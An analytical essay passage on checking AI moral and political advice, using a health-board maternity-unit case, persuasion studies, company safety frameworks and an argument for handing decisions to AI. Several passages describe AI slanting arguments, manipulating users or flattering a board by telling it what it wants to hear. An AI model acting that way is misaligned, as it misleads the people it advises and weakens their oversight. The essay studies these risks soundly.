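Like the kidney choices, such lapses are a reason to distrust a model's answers but don't show which ones are wrong. A model with no lapses could still have bad values. Lazar describes a libertarian who builds a whole morality on selfish non-interference. Lazar would count such a view as reasonable, though arguably bad, and he worries about a superintelligent system that held a view like that.

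The philosopher Matthieu Queloz raises the deeper objection that truths about values may not form a system. Coherence is a good guide when people investigate a river, because all true statements about the river have to fit together, so if two measurements conflict, at least one is wrong. But McGrath thinks that ordinary moral thinking has conflicting commitments to producing the best consequences and to refusing to do certain things to people whatever the consequences, and that these may be impossible to reconcile. If both commitments are correct, an adviser could become more coherent by dropping one and end up further from the truth.

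This objection doesn't excuse the lapses that Lazar and his co-authors found. Even if liberty and equality can't be fitted into one system, there is no good reason to choose saving 50 lives less often than saving 40 when the alternative is the same. Tests that vary the amount of a single good are therefore fairly sound. Requiring an adviser to derive all its recommendations from one consistent set of principles is much more doubtful, because an adviser that admits an unresolved conflict might be describing morality more accurately.

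### Asking people what they think of the advice

The simplest approach is to show people the advice and ask whether it seems good. In *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (2025), Dillion and colleagues compared GPT-4o with a newspaper ethicist. Zhu and Lazar cite their result as an exception to a mostly sceptical body of research. The study measured how expert the advice seemed to people, and people have to rely on that impression if the credentials problem is as serious as McGrath and Cholbi think.

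An earlier small experiment by Lazar's group gave a similar result. People and models wrote moral analyses of twelve cases. Judges compared the analyses in pairs, without knowing who had written them, and rated the models' at least as favourably as the human ones. The models did less well relative to people when the researchers added irrelevant detail to the cases. Lazar now puts limited weight on such ratings, because length and style often influence them.

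If nearly everyone who reads an adviser's recommendations finds them callous or bizarre, that is a reason to look for another adviser. It also matters to a public body whether people can accept the reasons for its decisions. But people can't use approval to identify an adviser whose judgment is better than the public's. McGrath notes that when many decent people take part in a wrong practice, their participation looks like evidence that it is acceptable. In a country where most people approved of slavery, an adviser that called for abolition would have scored badly in a survey.

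## What greater capability changes in moral and political advice

The health board can't look up how much weight to give a family's journey, however capable its adviser is. But a more capable adviser might defeat other checks the board relies on, make checking take more effort, or do more harm when nobody checks. It might also make parts of the advice easier to check.

### Moral arguments too long or subtle to assess

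Someone who is good at moral reasoning notices when a principle that works well in one case has a terrible implication in another, and can weigh many competing considerations without contradicting herself. *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (2026) similarly describes effective moral persuasion as often requiring coherent reasoning that combines competing considerations and stays consistent across scenarios. An AI system could in principle be much better at such reasoning than any human, and might then offer arguments that people can't assess.

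Suppose the AI gives the board an argument made of 60 comparisons. A long journey is about as bad as an extra month on the waiting list for a hip operation, the extra month is about as bad as something else, and so on until the last comparison is with losing some days of life. On careful reflection, the member who values sparing a family the journey at 0.2 life-years would rate each item 2% worse than the next, but he doesn't notice differences that small. After 60 comparisons, his weight has shrunk to

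0.2 × 0.98⁶⁰ ≈ 0.06

which is below the break-even point of 0.1, so he now votes to close the unit.

The member's one good defence is to ignore the steps and ask himself whether a long journey is really only as bad as losing three weeks of life. If that seems clearly wrong, he can reject the argument without finding the mistake. But a good argument should sometimes change a person's mind about a conclusion that seemed wrong at first, as Bentham's arguments about animals should have done for many of his contemporaries. The member can't easily tell whether this is such an argument or whether 60 small slips have misled him.

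A weak adviser probably couldn't write 60 comparisons that all seemed fair, so greater capability can remove a check that people used to have. This is the strongest version of the claim that checking depends on capability. The board loses its ability to follow the reasoning, but it never had a way to look up the weight.

It isn't clear that current models have much of this skill, even when they sound as if they do. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) examined how 13 models justified their choices in moral dilemmas and sorted the justifications by stage of moral development. All 13 mostly gave justifications from stages 5 and 6, the most advanced, a very different pattern from that of humans. But some gave these justifications for choices typical of much lower stages. A sophisticated justification was therefore poor evidence of how a model had reached its choice.

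### An adviser that can argue for either side

A board can also learn less from a good argument when the AI is more capable. Carlsmith's police investigator had less reason to believe a detailed alibi if the suspect was clever enough to have invented it. Likewise, a board has less reason to believe a convincing moral argument if the AI could have argued as convincingly for a wrong conclusion. *Artificial Influence* (2023) points out that an AI system can write many replies and select the most persuasive one, much as a politician could choose the best speech from a team of speechwriters.

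Suppose the board thinks there is an even chance that it would favour closing the unit after enough careful thought. Let p be the probability that the adviser can write a convincing case for closing if the board would favour it, and q the probability that it can do so if the board wouldn't. After reading a convincing case, the board should put the chance that it would favour closing at

p / (p + q)

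This is 75% for a weak adviser with p at 60% and q at 20%, but about 52% for a strong adviser with p at 98% and q at 90%, so the board learns almost nothing from the strong adviser's argument.

This assumes that the adviser would have argued for closing either way. An honest adviser would work out which option was better and argue only for that one, so its choice of side would be informative. But the board would then be relying on the adviser's judgment, which brings back the credentials problem. As a simple precaution, the board can also ask the adviser for the best case for keeping the unit. If both cases are equally convincing, the board at least knows not to rely on either.

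Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) show in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* how easily a recent model can do this. They had GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model, write four replies to each of a set of everyday dilemmas, using each of two competing values to support each of two options. In one dilemma, a person has to choose between going to her close friend Maya's birthday party and preparing for a presentation at work. For someone who cares most about other people, one reply recommends going because being there shows that she cares about Maya. Another recommends staying at home because caring for Maya also means maintaining the friendship without overextending herself. Human annotators who hadn't seen the intended labels could usually identify both the recommendation and the value used to support it.

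A user might check advice by asking whether its reasons reflect what she cares about. Both replies would pass, so she couldn't use this check to decide whether to go to the party, though she could still use it to catch an adviser that ignored her values.

People seem to care about this kind of match. Park's group measured the values of 121 people with a questionnaire and showed them three AI advisers across eight dilemmas. The first adviser recommended the option that the person's values seemed to favour and gave reasons based on those values. The second recommended the same option for reasons based on the competing value. The third reasoned from the person's own values but recommended the opposite option. Participants chose the third as the adviser they would want to ask 40% of the time, the first 31% and the second 29%.

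Park and colleagues suggest that people may want an alternative that still starts from what they care about. That would be sensible, a little like asking a friend to argue the other side. However, the researchers inferred each person's favoured option from the questionnaire, so some participants may have already agreed with the "opposite" recommendation. The study also didn't compare weaker and stronger models, so it is better evidence about whether shared reasons can serve as a substitute check than about how that check changes with capability.

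If an AI adviser can argue for anything, telling it to be accurate is a partial remedy on factual questions. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, found that people were not inherently less susceptible to AI that misled them than to AI that informed them. But telling the model to provide only accurate information made it much worse at promoting conspiracy theories, presumably because it is hard to make a good case for a false theory without saying false things. This instruction would help the board much less, because an adviser can argue for a weight of 0.05 or 0.2 without making a factual error.

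### How people responded to moral advice from an older model

The argument so far assumes that people would check moral arguments if they could. *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett, 2026) tested what people in the United Kingdom did with advice from GPT-4o, a model from 2024. In one dilemma, someone promises to sell an old laptop to an uncle for $200, then finds that it would sell for $300 online. Participants read four sentences of advice for either keeping the promise or taking the extra money. They marked what they thought the person should do on a 100-point scale from the self-interested option to the altruistic one.

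The first experiment had 189 participants and six dilemmas. The researchers told some participants that the advice came from ChatGPT and others that it came from a philosopher with a PhD, although GPT-4o had written all of it. People who read self-interested advice gave answers about 13 points more self-interested than people who read altruistic advice. Participants rated the philosopher as more reliable than ChatGPT, but the advice attributed to the philosopher was not significantly more persuasive.

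The second experiment tested whether people would discount advice from a source that had already performed badly. Its 490 participants answered a dilemma, tried out a system called AdviceAI, and then answered the dilemma again with AdviceAI's recommendation shown. AdviceAI was GPT-4o, which the researchers had instructed to be either helpful or useless during the tryout. When one participant asked the useless version how to handle teammates who weren't doing their share, it recommended daily interpretive dance and at least three varieties of potted plants. Participants rated the useless version about 70 points lower than the helpful one on a 100-point scale.

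Both versions then gave the same sensible-sounding advice about the dilemma. Participants' judgments moved by 18.5 points on average. This figure appears to average the size of each change regardless of direction, so the net movement towards the advice was smaller. The study's estimates imply that people moved about 18 points towards self-interested advice and between 6 and 11 points towards altruistic advice.

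Although people had formed an accurate opinion of the adviser, its earlier performance made no detectable difference to how far its advice moved them. An effect may have gone undetected, but the estimates suggest that a bad record reduced the advice's influence by roughly a fifth at most.

Participants might have ignored the adviser's record because they were judging its reasons, which would have been reasonable. The third experiment tested this with 663 people, using only self-interested advice. Some participants saw the same reasons as before. Others saw a recommendation without reasons, plus a neutral restatement of the dilemma to match the length. The rest saw absurd reasons, for example that laptops can become sentient and might feel underappreciated if they sold for only $200.

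Advice with good reasons did not move judgments significantly further than advice with no reasons, although participants who read the good reasons were more likely to say that the reasons had made them rethink their answer. Across those two groups, judgments moved about 8 points towards the advice. Absurd reasons pushed people about 7 points away from it, which the researchers hadn't predicted.

Landes and colleagues conclude that people check whether advice seems good enough and defer to it if nothing looks obviously wrong. This may be reasonable for a close call about a laptop, and the effects were far from overwhelming. The experiments also used short, one-off advice, so people might be more careful with decisions that affect their own lives. But the results are hard to reconcile with the idea that checking works until AI becomes too capable. The model was far weaker than those of 2026,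 and the reasons were four sentences long, so anyone could have assessed them with almost no effort, but many people still did little checking.

Greater capability could still make bad advice harder to spot for people who rely on noticing obvious mistakes. The one check that clearly worked was noticing absurd reasons, and better models seldom give absurd reasons, even for bad recommendations.

### What makes an AI system persuasive

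If people mostly accept advice that seems good enough, it matters how persuasive that advice can become. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues tried to separate the effect of a model's size from the effects of its training and instructions. In three experiments, 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom discussed political issues with one of 19 models. The researchers measured how far each conversation moved people towards the position the model argued for, compared with people who had no such conversation.

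Larger models were somewhat more persuasive. Each tenfold increase in the computing power used to train a model was associated with a gain in persuasiveness of about 1.6 percentage points. The gain was about 1.8 points when the researchers gave models of different sizes the same additional training for conversation. Among models additionally trained by their developers, the estimated gain was only 0.3 points, and the true gain could easily be zero.

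Additional training made a larger difference than scale. Two versions of GPT-4o, thought to be the same size but with different additional training, differed by 3.5 points. The researchers estimated that even a hundredfold increase in computing power would add only 3.2 points. They also trained a second model to predict which replies would change people's minds, and used it to choose the best of at least 12 candidate replies at each turn. This raised the effect of a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, from about 6 points to 9, making it at least as persuasive as the older version of GPT-4o, a much larger model.

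Instructions also affected how persuasive the models were. Telling models to concentrate on facts and evidence moved people 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for telling them only to be as persuasive as possible. But models often became less accurate when they became more persuasive. When the newer GPT-4o was told to use facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were rated accurate in fact-checking, compared with 78% under other instructions. The false claims may have been a side effect, since telling a model to make things up did not make it significantly more persuasive.

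These results separate the effect of size from that of training, but they don't fully isolate capability. Developers also use additional training to make models more capable, and the newer GPT-4o may have been better in other ways too. Still, a small model became much more persuasive without any sign that its political judgment had improved, so an adviser's persuasiveness is little evidence of how good its judgment is.

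Later experiments compared newer models with unusually persuasive people. For *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) recruited 56 elite competitive debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues, spent about eight hours preparing on average, and could win up to £1,000. The AI systems still moved people 4.6 points further than the debaters did. Coaching with a tool that showed the debaters what the AI would have said in their place narrowed the gap but didn't close it.

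When the researchers made the AI systems write at a human pace, with messages of about 50 words instead of nearly 300, the systems were no more persuasive than the coached debaters. The number of checkable claims in a conversation fell from about 37 to about 12, and differences in the number of claims could statistically account for most of the AI's advantage over humans. In these experiments, the AI seems to have persuaded people mainly by making more claims, which is some evidence against the worry that it persuades them with arguments too subtle for them to follow.

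An AI that makes more claims is also harder to check. A typical conversation lasted about 14 minutes, so 37 claims means a new one roughly every 23 seconds. At two minutes per claim, looking up all of them would take more than an hour, compared with 24 minutes for the slower AI. Participants seem to have been poor at judging accuracy during the conversation. The share of a persuader's claims that were false was almost unrelated to whether people felt that their partner had lied or made things up.

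Greater capability clearly made checking take more effort here, but that partly depends on how people use the system. The health board could ask for a one-page recommendation with its five most important claims, and check all five before the vote. That would prevent 32 other claims from influencing the decision unchecked.

### When nobody checks

A more persuasive adviser also does more damage when its advice is bad. Suppose 200 health authorities ask an AI whether to close a maternity unit, and in 10% of cases it recommends something the authority would reject after careful thought. If 30% of authorities follow the advice unchecked, whether it is good or bad, 6 make a mistake. If a more persuasive system gets 80% to follow it, 16 make a mistake. That system would have to cut its error rate from 10% to 3.75% to bring the number of mistakes back to 6.

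A more capable system might manage that on factual questions, but there is less reason to expect it to improve similarly at weighing lives against journeys. This supports the claim that the harm from unchecked advice depends on capability. The harm grows gradually as more people follow the advice, so this doesn't imply a threshold.

AI can also affect what people do, at least when the stakes are small. In one of the 2026 experiments, people could donate some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after a conversation. An AI system raised donations by about 21 pence per person, compared with 7 pence for professional fundraisers from a firm that had previously raised money for the charity.

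When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants in the political experiments again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. This is reassuring for someone who talks to an AI once, months before an election, but much less so for a board that votes the same afternoon and may regret its decision after the midwives have left. The participants were also paid volunteers chatting with strangers, so nobody knows whether the AI would do as well with a board that argues about its advice.

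People already seem more cautious about letting AI act than about asking it for advice. After seeing the three advisers, Park's participants considered new tasks, such as responding to a conflict with someone close to them or screening job applicants. They declined to consult any adviser in 12% of cases, but refused to let any of them act in 38%. They declined help drafting a reply to a friend in 27% of cases. Participants who held one of the competing values much more strongly than the other were more likely to decline advice and drafting help.

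This caution makes sense if people expect to examine advice before they follow it. But the experiments by Landes's group suggest that many people would examine it only briefly. If so, the difference between an AI advising and an AI acting is smaller than it looks. Park's study recorded hypothetical choices, so people might behave differently when an AI could save them real work.

### How a more capable adviser can help

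A more capable adviser can also do some of the checking, such as narrowing the estimate of how many life-years a stroke team would gain. In the political experiments, larger models were reliably more accurate than smaller ones given the same additional training. The most persuasive models weren't the most accurate, so the board would do better with a system trained for accuracy than with one trained to persuade.

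An AI system can also correct false beliefs that affect a decision. Costello and colleagues found that AI produced more large changes in belief when it argued against a conspiracy theory than when it argued for one. A later correction could also undo the effect of the misleading conversation. If some board members wrongly believed the unit had an unusually high death rate, an accurate adviser might persuade them otherwise, and they could confirm the correction in the hospital's records.

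A more capable AI could also find trade-offs the board has missed. Suppose it breaks down the 40 life-years by postcode and finds that 36 would go to people in the town, which already has a hospital, and 4 to the rural district that would lose its maternity unit. The board can confirm this from patient records in a few hours, even if none of its members would have thought to look. The AI's greater ability has made an important part of the decision easier to check.

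An adviser could still steer the vote without saying anything false by reporting only the trade-offs that counted against closure. The members would also have to decide how much it matters that the town gets nine-tenths of the benefit. A more capable adviser could therefore leave them with more value judgments to make than they had before they asked.

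## Whether capability thresholds suit ethical and political recommendations

A more capable adviser can be harder to check, more persuasive and more widely used, so it may seem sensible to set a level of capability above which nobody should rely on its advice. The argument for doing so has four steps:

1. Below some level of capability, people can check an AI's advice.
2. Above that level, they can't.
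3. It is acceptable to rely on advice only if people can check it.
4. So it is acceptable to rely on an AI's advice only below that level.

This works fairly well for a 900-page report on flood defences. For the health board, step 1 is false, because even with a weak adviser, nobody can look up how much weight to give a family's journey. Under step 3, the board would then not be allowed to rely on anyone's advice about closures. But the board has to vote, and a vote to keep the unit open also depends on a view about the journeys.

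A supporter of thresholds could relax step 3 and let the board rely on the AI for the facts, as long as the members choose the weight themselves. That seems right, but then the threshold applies only to the facts, and the members should choose the weight however capable the AI is.

A capability threshold could also make people less careful about systems below it. Suppose a health authority approves advice from any model below the threshold, and one of these models enters 0.05 life-years per journey in a spreadsheet. Staff might never ask where the figure came from, because the authority has already classed the model as safe to rely on.

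### Why a threshold might still be useful

A capability threshold could be useful in the same way as a speed limit. Driving at 31 miles an hour is hardly more dangerous than driving at 29, and some people drive safely at 40, but the police enforce a limit because they can measure speed much more easily than recklessness. A regulator can measure an AI system's capabilities before its release, but can't measure whether it gives the right weight to ethical considerations. If more capable systems tend to influence more people, a threshold could mark the point at which developers must take extra precautions, even if it doesn't separate advice people can check from advice they can't.

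The threshold could also differ between kinds of question. A hospital might let a modestly capable model suggest doses that a pharmacist then looks up. A government might want independent reviewers to examine any system that advises all its ministries.

OpenAI proposed thresholds of a more general kind in November 2026. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, by its chief executive Sam Altman, its president Greg Brockman and the company, calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), developers would have to show that they have adequate safeguards before going past each threshold. OpenAI thinks the most promising basis for the thresholds is perplexity, used alongside other evaluations. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If the model gave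 probabilities p₁ to p_N to the N words that actually came next, its perplexity is

(p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N)

A model that gave every correct word a probability of 1 in 8 would have a perplexity of 8. Raising that probability to 1 in 4 would lower the perplexity to 4, which is better.

Developers can calculate a model's perplexity precisely, but a threshold based on it could miss a large change in the model's influence. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues made a small model more persuasive by having a second model pick its replies. The small model itself hadn't changed, so its perplexity hadn't either. OpenAI's main concern is keeping control of superintelligence, which is a different problem, but a regulator worried about influence would do better to measure persuasion directly or count how many authorities use the same adviser. A weak system that advises 200 health authorities may need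 more scrutiny than a strong one that advises one.

### How AI companies treat manipulation

Google DeepMind announced a threshold for influence in September 2025. Under the current wording in its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model reaches the threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes situations and severe additional harm could reasonably result. The company calls the threshold exploratory. It recommends fairly strong security for such models, but not its strictest levels, because the harm would come more slowly than in some other scenarios and society could defend itself.

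The company also tests for manipulation with human participants. In the method Google DeepMind (2026) described in March, researchers measure people's attitudes, then randomly assign them to one of three groups. One group interacts with an AI under explicit steering, another with an AI under less explicit steering, and the third has no AI. The researchers then measure attitudes again and look at what people do. They track how well the manipulation works (efficacy) and how often the model attempts it (propensity).

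These experiments can show how much an AI influences people, but someone still has to judge whether the influence was harmful. That judgment is easy if the AI talked people into a fraudulent investment. If it made them more supportive of legalising assisted dying, many opponents of legalisation would call the influence harmful and many supporters would disagree. A threshold for harmful manipulation therefore depends on contested values as well as measurements.

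The threshold also covers misuse, which means using the model to cause harm. A health board that sincerely asks for advice and gets a questionable weight isn't misusing the model. Under the framework, a model that reaches none of the thresholds poses an acceptable level of risk, but this applies only to the severe risks the framework covers, and Google has other policies for the rest. The result therefore doesn't mean that the model's moral advice has been approved. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review of the latest version, also criticizes the framework for relying on the company's internal judgment, with limited accountability to outsiders.

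OpenAI once had a threshold for persuasion but dropped it. Its first safety framework graded persuasion from low to critical, with critical meaning that a model could convince almost anyone to act on a belief that went against their own interests. The current version, *Preparedness Framework* (2025), tracks three other areas of capability. OpenAI said that persuasion risks didn't fit its definition of severe harm. Zvi Mowshowitz found that reason unconvincing in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*. An AI safety researcher outside OpenAI told Fortune (2025) that the change seemed reasonable, because persuasion is hard to test before release and is a vaguer risk than, say, help with making a biological weapon. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (August 2026) reported that the company was preparing another version of the framework.

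OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document that the company wrote to comply with laws in California and the European Union, lists harmful manipulation, including election interference, among the risks it covers. It sets out three capability tiers each for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, but none for manipulation. OpenAI says it may be better to monitor how people use a model after release than to test the model beforehand. The framework's definition of severe harm includes single incidents that kill more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. A bad weight that closed 200 maternity units might never produce an incident that size, because the harm would be spread across many districts and years.

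An earlier version of Anthropic's safety policy, from October 2024, left persuasion out of its thresholds because the company thought the capability wasn't yet understood well enough.

### Other ways to decide when to rely on advice

People could decide how to check an AI's answer by the kind of question it is answering rather than by how capable it is. They would check factual answers in the usual ways and decide questions of value themselves. This matches the source of the difficulty better than a capability threshold does, but many questions involve both facts and values. If the board asks whether a midwife-led unit would be safe, it is asking both how high the risk is and whether that is low enough. The AI can estimate that one birth in 5,000 would end in a death that a hospital could have prevented, but the board still has to decide whether that is acceptable. If the AI also separated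 the facts from the value judgments, it could label its own value judgments as facts.

Another approach is to consider who has the authority to decide. In *Moral Disagreement and the Limits of AI Value Alignment*, Schuster and Kilov (2025) examine three ways of giving AI systems values: collecting many people's judgments, training on which answers people prefer, and training on written principles. They argue that when reasonable people disagree morally, none of these methods provides enough reason to believe that a controversial answer is right, or gives that answer the political legitimacy it would need to settle the matter for people who reject it.

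An answer can have one of these without the other. Suppose the right weight for a long journey is 0.12 life-years, and an AI system somehow knows this. The board, using 0.05, votes to close the unit. The board was wrong, but it was still entitled to make the decision. In *Democratic Authority* (2008), the political philosopher David Estlund argues that being right doesn't make someone the boss, and he calls the opposite assumption the expert/boss fallacy. He also argues that even if some people do have better political judgment, others could reasonably object to any particular choice of who those people are. The credentials problem makes that objection easy to raise against an AI.

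Estlund's argument applies to a weak AI system as much as to a superintelligence, so authority doesn't depend on a capability threshold. But having the authority to decide doesn't help the board choose how to vote. Legitimate bodies can make terrible decisions, so the members still need some way to judge the advice.

The AI could also set out the options and their trade-offs without recommending one. Companies are moving partly in this direction. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that under OpenAI's revised guidelines from October 2026, human agency is one of five core values and models should help users make their own decisions. OpenAI says its current models don't yet fully follow the guidelines.

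This leaves the weighing to the board, but the AI can still influence the vote by how it describes the options. Suppose the region has 500,000 residents. The AI could say that closing the unit would let eight people a year live five years longer, or that it would gain the average resident 42 minutes of life a year. Both are accurate, since each adds up to 40 life-years, but the second makes the benefit sound trivial. The board could ask for several descriptions of each option, though it would have to notice that the wording mattered.

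Neutrality rules try to deal with this kind of slant. Stray (2025), in *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI*, first rejects some simpler rules. Developers could train a model to have no effect on how people vote, but the model might then hide good arguments or lie to stop people from changing their minds. A chatbot that moves people towards a candidate also isn't necessarily biased, since they may have heard a good argument. Developers could instead require the model to tell the truth, but a selection of true facts can be very misleading.

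Stray proposes that, on controversial questions, an AI should by default give the answer with "maximum equal approval". Researchers would ask people on each side whether an answer fairly includes their perspective. Equal shares of each side should say yes, and the shares should be as high as possible. Suppose that supporters and opponents of closing the unit approve of four possible answers at these rates:

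| Answer | Supporters who approve | Opponents who approve |
|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 30% |
| B | 55% | 55% |
| C | 20% | 20% |
| D | 60% | 56% |

The rule picks B because A is one-sided and C is worse than B. Taken literally, it also prefers B to D, although both sides like D more. In practice it would make sense to allow a small difference.

The test is practical because people can run it without knowing which side is right, and it works the same way for weak and strong models. But somebody has to decide what counts as a side. Stray would include positions that many people hold, or perhaps ones that matter greatly to those affected. He counts each side equally whatever its size, which would protect the rural families if the researchers recognised them as a side. If the researchers surveyed only the two main political parties, an answer could get equal approval from both and still leave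 the families out.

Russell Vought's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), a memorandum known as M-26-04, requires United States federal agencies to include two principles in their contracts for language models. "Truth-seeking" means that a model should answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" means that developers may not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgments into a model's outputs, unless the user prompts those judgments or can readily see them.

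Vendors must supply documents about the model and a way for users to report violations. An agency can also ask for the results of testing the model with paired prompts on political topics, and for the instructions the model follows when information is open to interpretation, among other things. If a vendor refuses to correct a violation, the agency can end the contract. In guidance from May, the Department of Energy (2026) describes enforcing both principles as an obligation for federal agencies. The memorandum doesn't cover national security systems, and it expires in December 2027 unless the government extends it.

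The rule has no capability threshold and, apart from the exceptions, covers any language model an agency buys. It does treat the type of question as relevant, and gives the example of a tool that summarises cybersecurity incidents, for which truth-seeking would probably be more relevant than neutrality. But it leaves agencies to judge whether an answer is neutral, and gives them no measure like Stray's. It also prohibits only judgments that developers encode on purpose, so the 0.05 in the spreadsheet might comply if nobody had put it there intentionally. Even a model that satisfied both Stray's measure and the memorandum wouldn't have shown the board which option was right, because neutrality is about treating people's views fairly.

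### The case for handing moral decisions to AI

Some people would reverse the threshold argument and rely on AI only once it is capable enough. For example, the philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026) argues in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, a guest essay for Forethought, that humans should eventually hand most high-stakes decisions to AI systems that reflect on morality and change their values in response. In the blogger's view, such systems could be more virtuous than people, far more intelligent, and fast enough to deal with rapid technological change.

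Bentham's Bulldog argues that AI advice isn't enough. If an AI system told people the answer to a hard moral question, many wouldn't believe it, and others might believe it but not care enough to act. Bentham's Bulldog guesses that a future shaped by a compromise among reasonable moral views would have less than a tenth of the value of the best possible future, and that a future nobody deliberately shaped would have less than a tenth of the value of the compromise. If moral facts exist and those guesses are right, leaving humans in charge could lose more than 99% of the possible value.

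The size of these stakes doesn't settle the question, because an AI system could also choose the wrong theory. The essay compares totalism, which judges a population by its total welfare, with critical-level theories, which count an extra life as an improvement only if its welfare is above a certain level. If a critical-level theory is correct, the future that totalism considers ideal could be actively bad. Say that a human-run future is worth 1 and the best future 100. Let q be the probability that the AI chooses the right theory, and let L be the value of the future if it chooses the wrong one. Handing over does better on average if

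100q + L(1 − q) > 1

q has to be only a little over 1% if the wrong future is worth 0, but over 34% if it is worth −50. So the argument depends on how likely the AI is to be right and how bad its mistakes would be, and people disagree about both for the same reasons they disagree about ethics.

Bentham's Bulldog sets conditions for handing decisions over to AI. People should have strong evidence that the systems have no hidden aims. The systems should be good at philosophy, coherent over time, intelligent enough for the decisions in question, and willing to revise their values. They should also have first made good low-stakes decisions, such as those involved in running a company. Current systems don't qualify, partly because their preferences aren't stable enough. Before any complete handover, people would spend a period making most high-stakes decisions in consultation with AI.

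These are sensible precautions, and people could test some of them. A company's accounts would provide evidence of commercial judgment. Testing whether a system is good at ethics is much harder. The essay suggests asking professional philosophers whether AI systems do philosophy better than the best humans, but philosophers disagree about which conclusions are right. A willingness to revise values is good only if the system responds to good arguments, and a system that gave in to clever bad arguments would seem just as open-minded.

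The essay compares a handover to representative democracy, in which voters already let other people decide for them. But voters can remove their representatives at the next election, and Estlund's question about authority would apply to any AI system they couldn't remove. Bentham's Bulldog replies that humans could keep control of nearby resources and the decisions they care about most. The essay adds that the current path might deny a say to huge numbers of digital minds, and that on some views the quality of decisions matters more than who makes them. Someone who accepts that the quality of decisions matters more has much less reason to insist on human authority, but this view is contested.

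Carlsmith expects sufficiently advanced AI systems to become capable of good philosophy by default, but thinks it will be harder to make them disposed to use that ability well. A system might be able to explain exactly why an argument for closing the unit is unfair and still tell the board what it wants to hear.

Carlsmith uses "good philosophy" to mean "human-like" philosophy, which involves extending familiar concepts to new cases in ways people would endorse. For example, people with rules about how to treat one another have to work out whether those rules forbid medical experiments on pigs. There may be no objectively correct way to do this, but people can still care a great deal about doing it in their own way. Humans also differ in how they extend their concepts, so "human-like" leaves open whose way the AI should follow. Carlsmith accepts this and compares it to the question of whom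 an AI should be aligned with.

His view is a problem for any threshold based only on capability, because two systems with the same test scores could use their abilities very differently. Manipulation is one of his most worrying examples. Very capable systems may invent ways of influencing people that nobody has thought of, and would then have to judge whether these count as manipulation, even in cases people can't understand. A company couldn't protect the public from such manipulation just by measuring how persuasive a system is.

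But he doesn't conclude that AI systems need a complete and correct moral theory before people can use them. People don't need sophisticated philosophy to see that killing everyone or lying about one's motives is wrong, and they get philosophical questions wrong all the time without causing a catastrophe. For now he would rather have systems that follow instructions and ask people when unsure than trust systems to remake themselves and the world. That is much closer to using AI as an adviser than to the handover Bentham's Bulldog wants.

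### A drug dose, a minimum wage and assisted dying

The different rules give quite different results on three requests that somebody might make of an AI adviser.

| | Drug dose | Minimum-wage rise | Law on assisted dying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability threshold | Useful when no reference covers the dose | Useful for the forecasts | Could limit influence on the public |
| Type of question | Mostly factual | Mixed | Mostly about values |
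| Authority | Patient and prescriber | Legislature | Legislature or voters |
| Options only | Often slower than a direct answer | Shows what each rate would do | Leaves the moral choice to people |
| Neutrality | Rarely relevant | Should include people without jobs | Fair, but approval may be low |

Suppose a doctor asks an AI for the dose of a drug for a child who weighs 18 kilograms. The reference dose is 15 milligrams per kilogram, or 270 milligrams. If the AI gives 2,700 milligrams, a pharmacist can catch the mistake in a minute, however capable the AI is. Now suppose a much more advanced system recommends 190 milligrams because of the child's genes and other medicines, and no reference book covers the combination. The pharmacist can no longer check the answer, so the threshold argument fits this case well. The hospital could require a trial before using such doses. If the trial went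 well, doctors could reasonably rely on the system without understanding how it worked out the dose.

Facts and values are harder to separate in the case of a minimum-wage rise. Suppose a rise would give a million workers an extra £1,500 a year each, or £1.5 billion in total. The AI predicts that 15,000 jobs would be lost, which is £100,000 in extra pay for each job lost. A minister who would accept the rise only if that ratio were at least £200,000 should vote against it. If the true number of lost jobs is 5,000, the ratio is £300,000 and she should vote in favour. A government could test the forecast by introducing the rise in some regions before others, and a more capable AI could help design the comparison.

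The £1.5 billion also has to come from somewhere, such as profits or higher prices. The minister has to decide whether moving a pound from a shop owner to a cleaner is an improvement, and by how much. An AI system that reports only the extra pay has already treated the transfer as an improvement. It would do better to show the gains, losses and likely job losses for several possible rates and let the legislature choose. A capability threshold could reasonably limit reliance on complicated, untested forecasts, but it wouldn't help anyone weigh the cleaner's gain against the shop owner's loss.

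A law on assisted dying raises factual questions too. Researchers can study how many people use similar laws elsewhere and what illnesses they have, although a country can't observe its own future both with the law and without it. Much of the disagreement would remain even if these questions were answered. Someone who believes that deliberately ending a life is always wrong, for example, would oppose the law whatever its predicted effects. Even the safeguards raise questions of value. If a dying woman says she doesn't want to be a burden on her daughter, people may disagree about whether she is under pressure or has a reason of her own.

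Here the best use for a threshold would be to limit an AI system's influence. Suppose 30 million people vote in a national referendum and half of them ask the same system for advice. If it changes the votes of 2% of those who ask, it changes 300,000 votes. The country would have good reason to want independent tests of the system and a fair account of both sides, perhaps using Stray's measure. Stray warns that on the most divisive questions even the best answer might get only 20% approval from each side. So voters could have good information and a fair process and still disagree about the law, and it would be up to them to decide.
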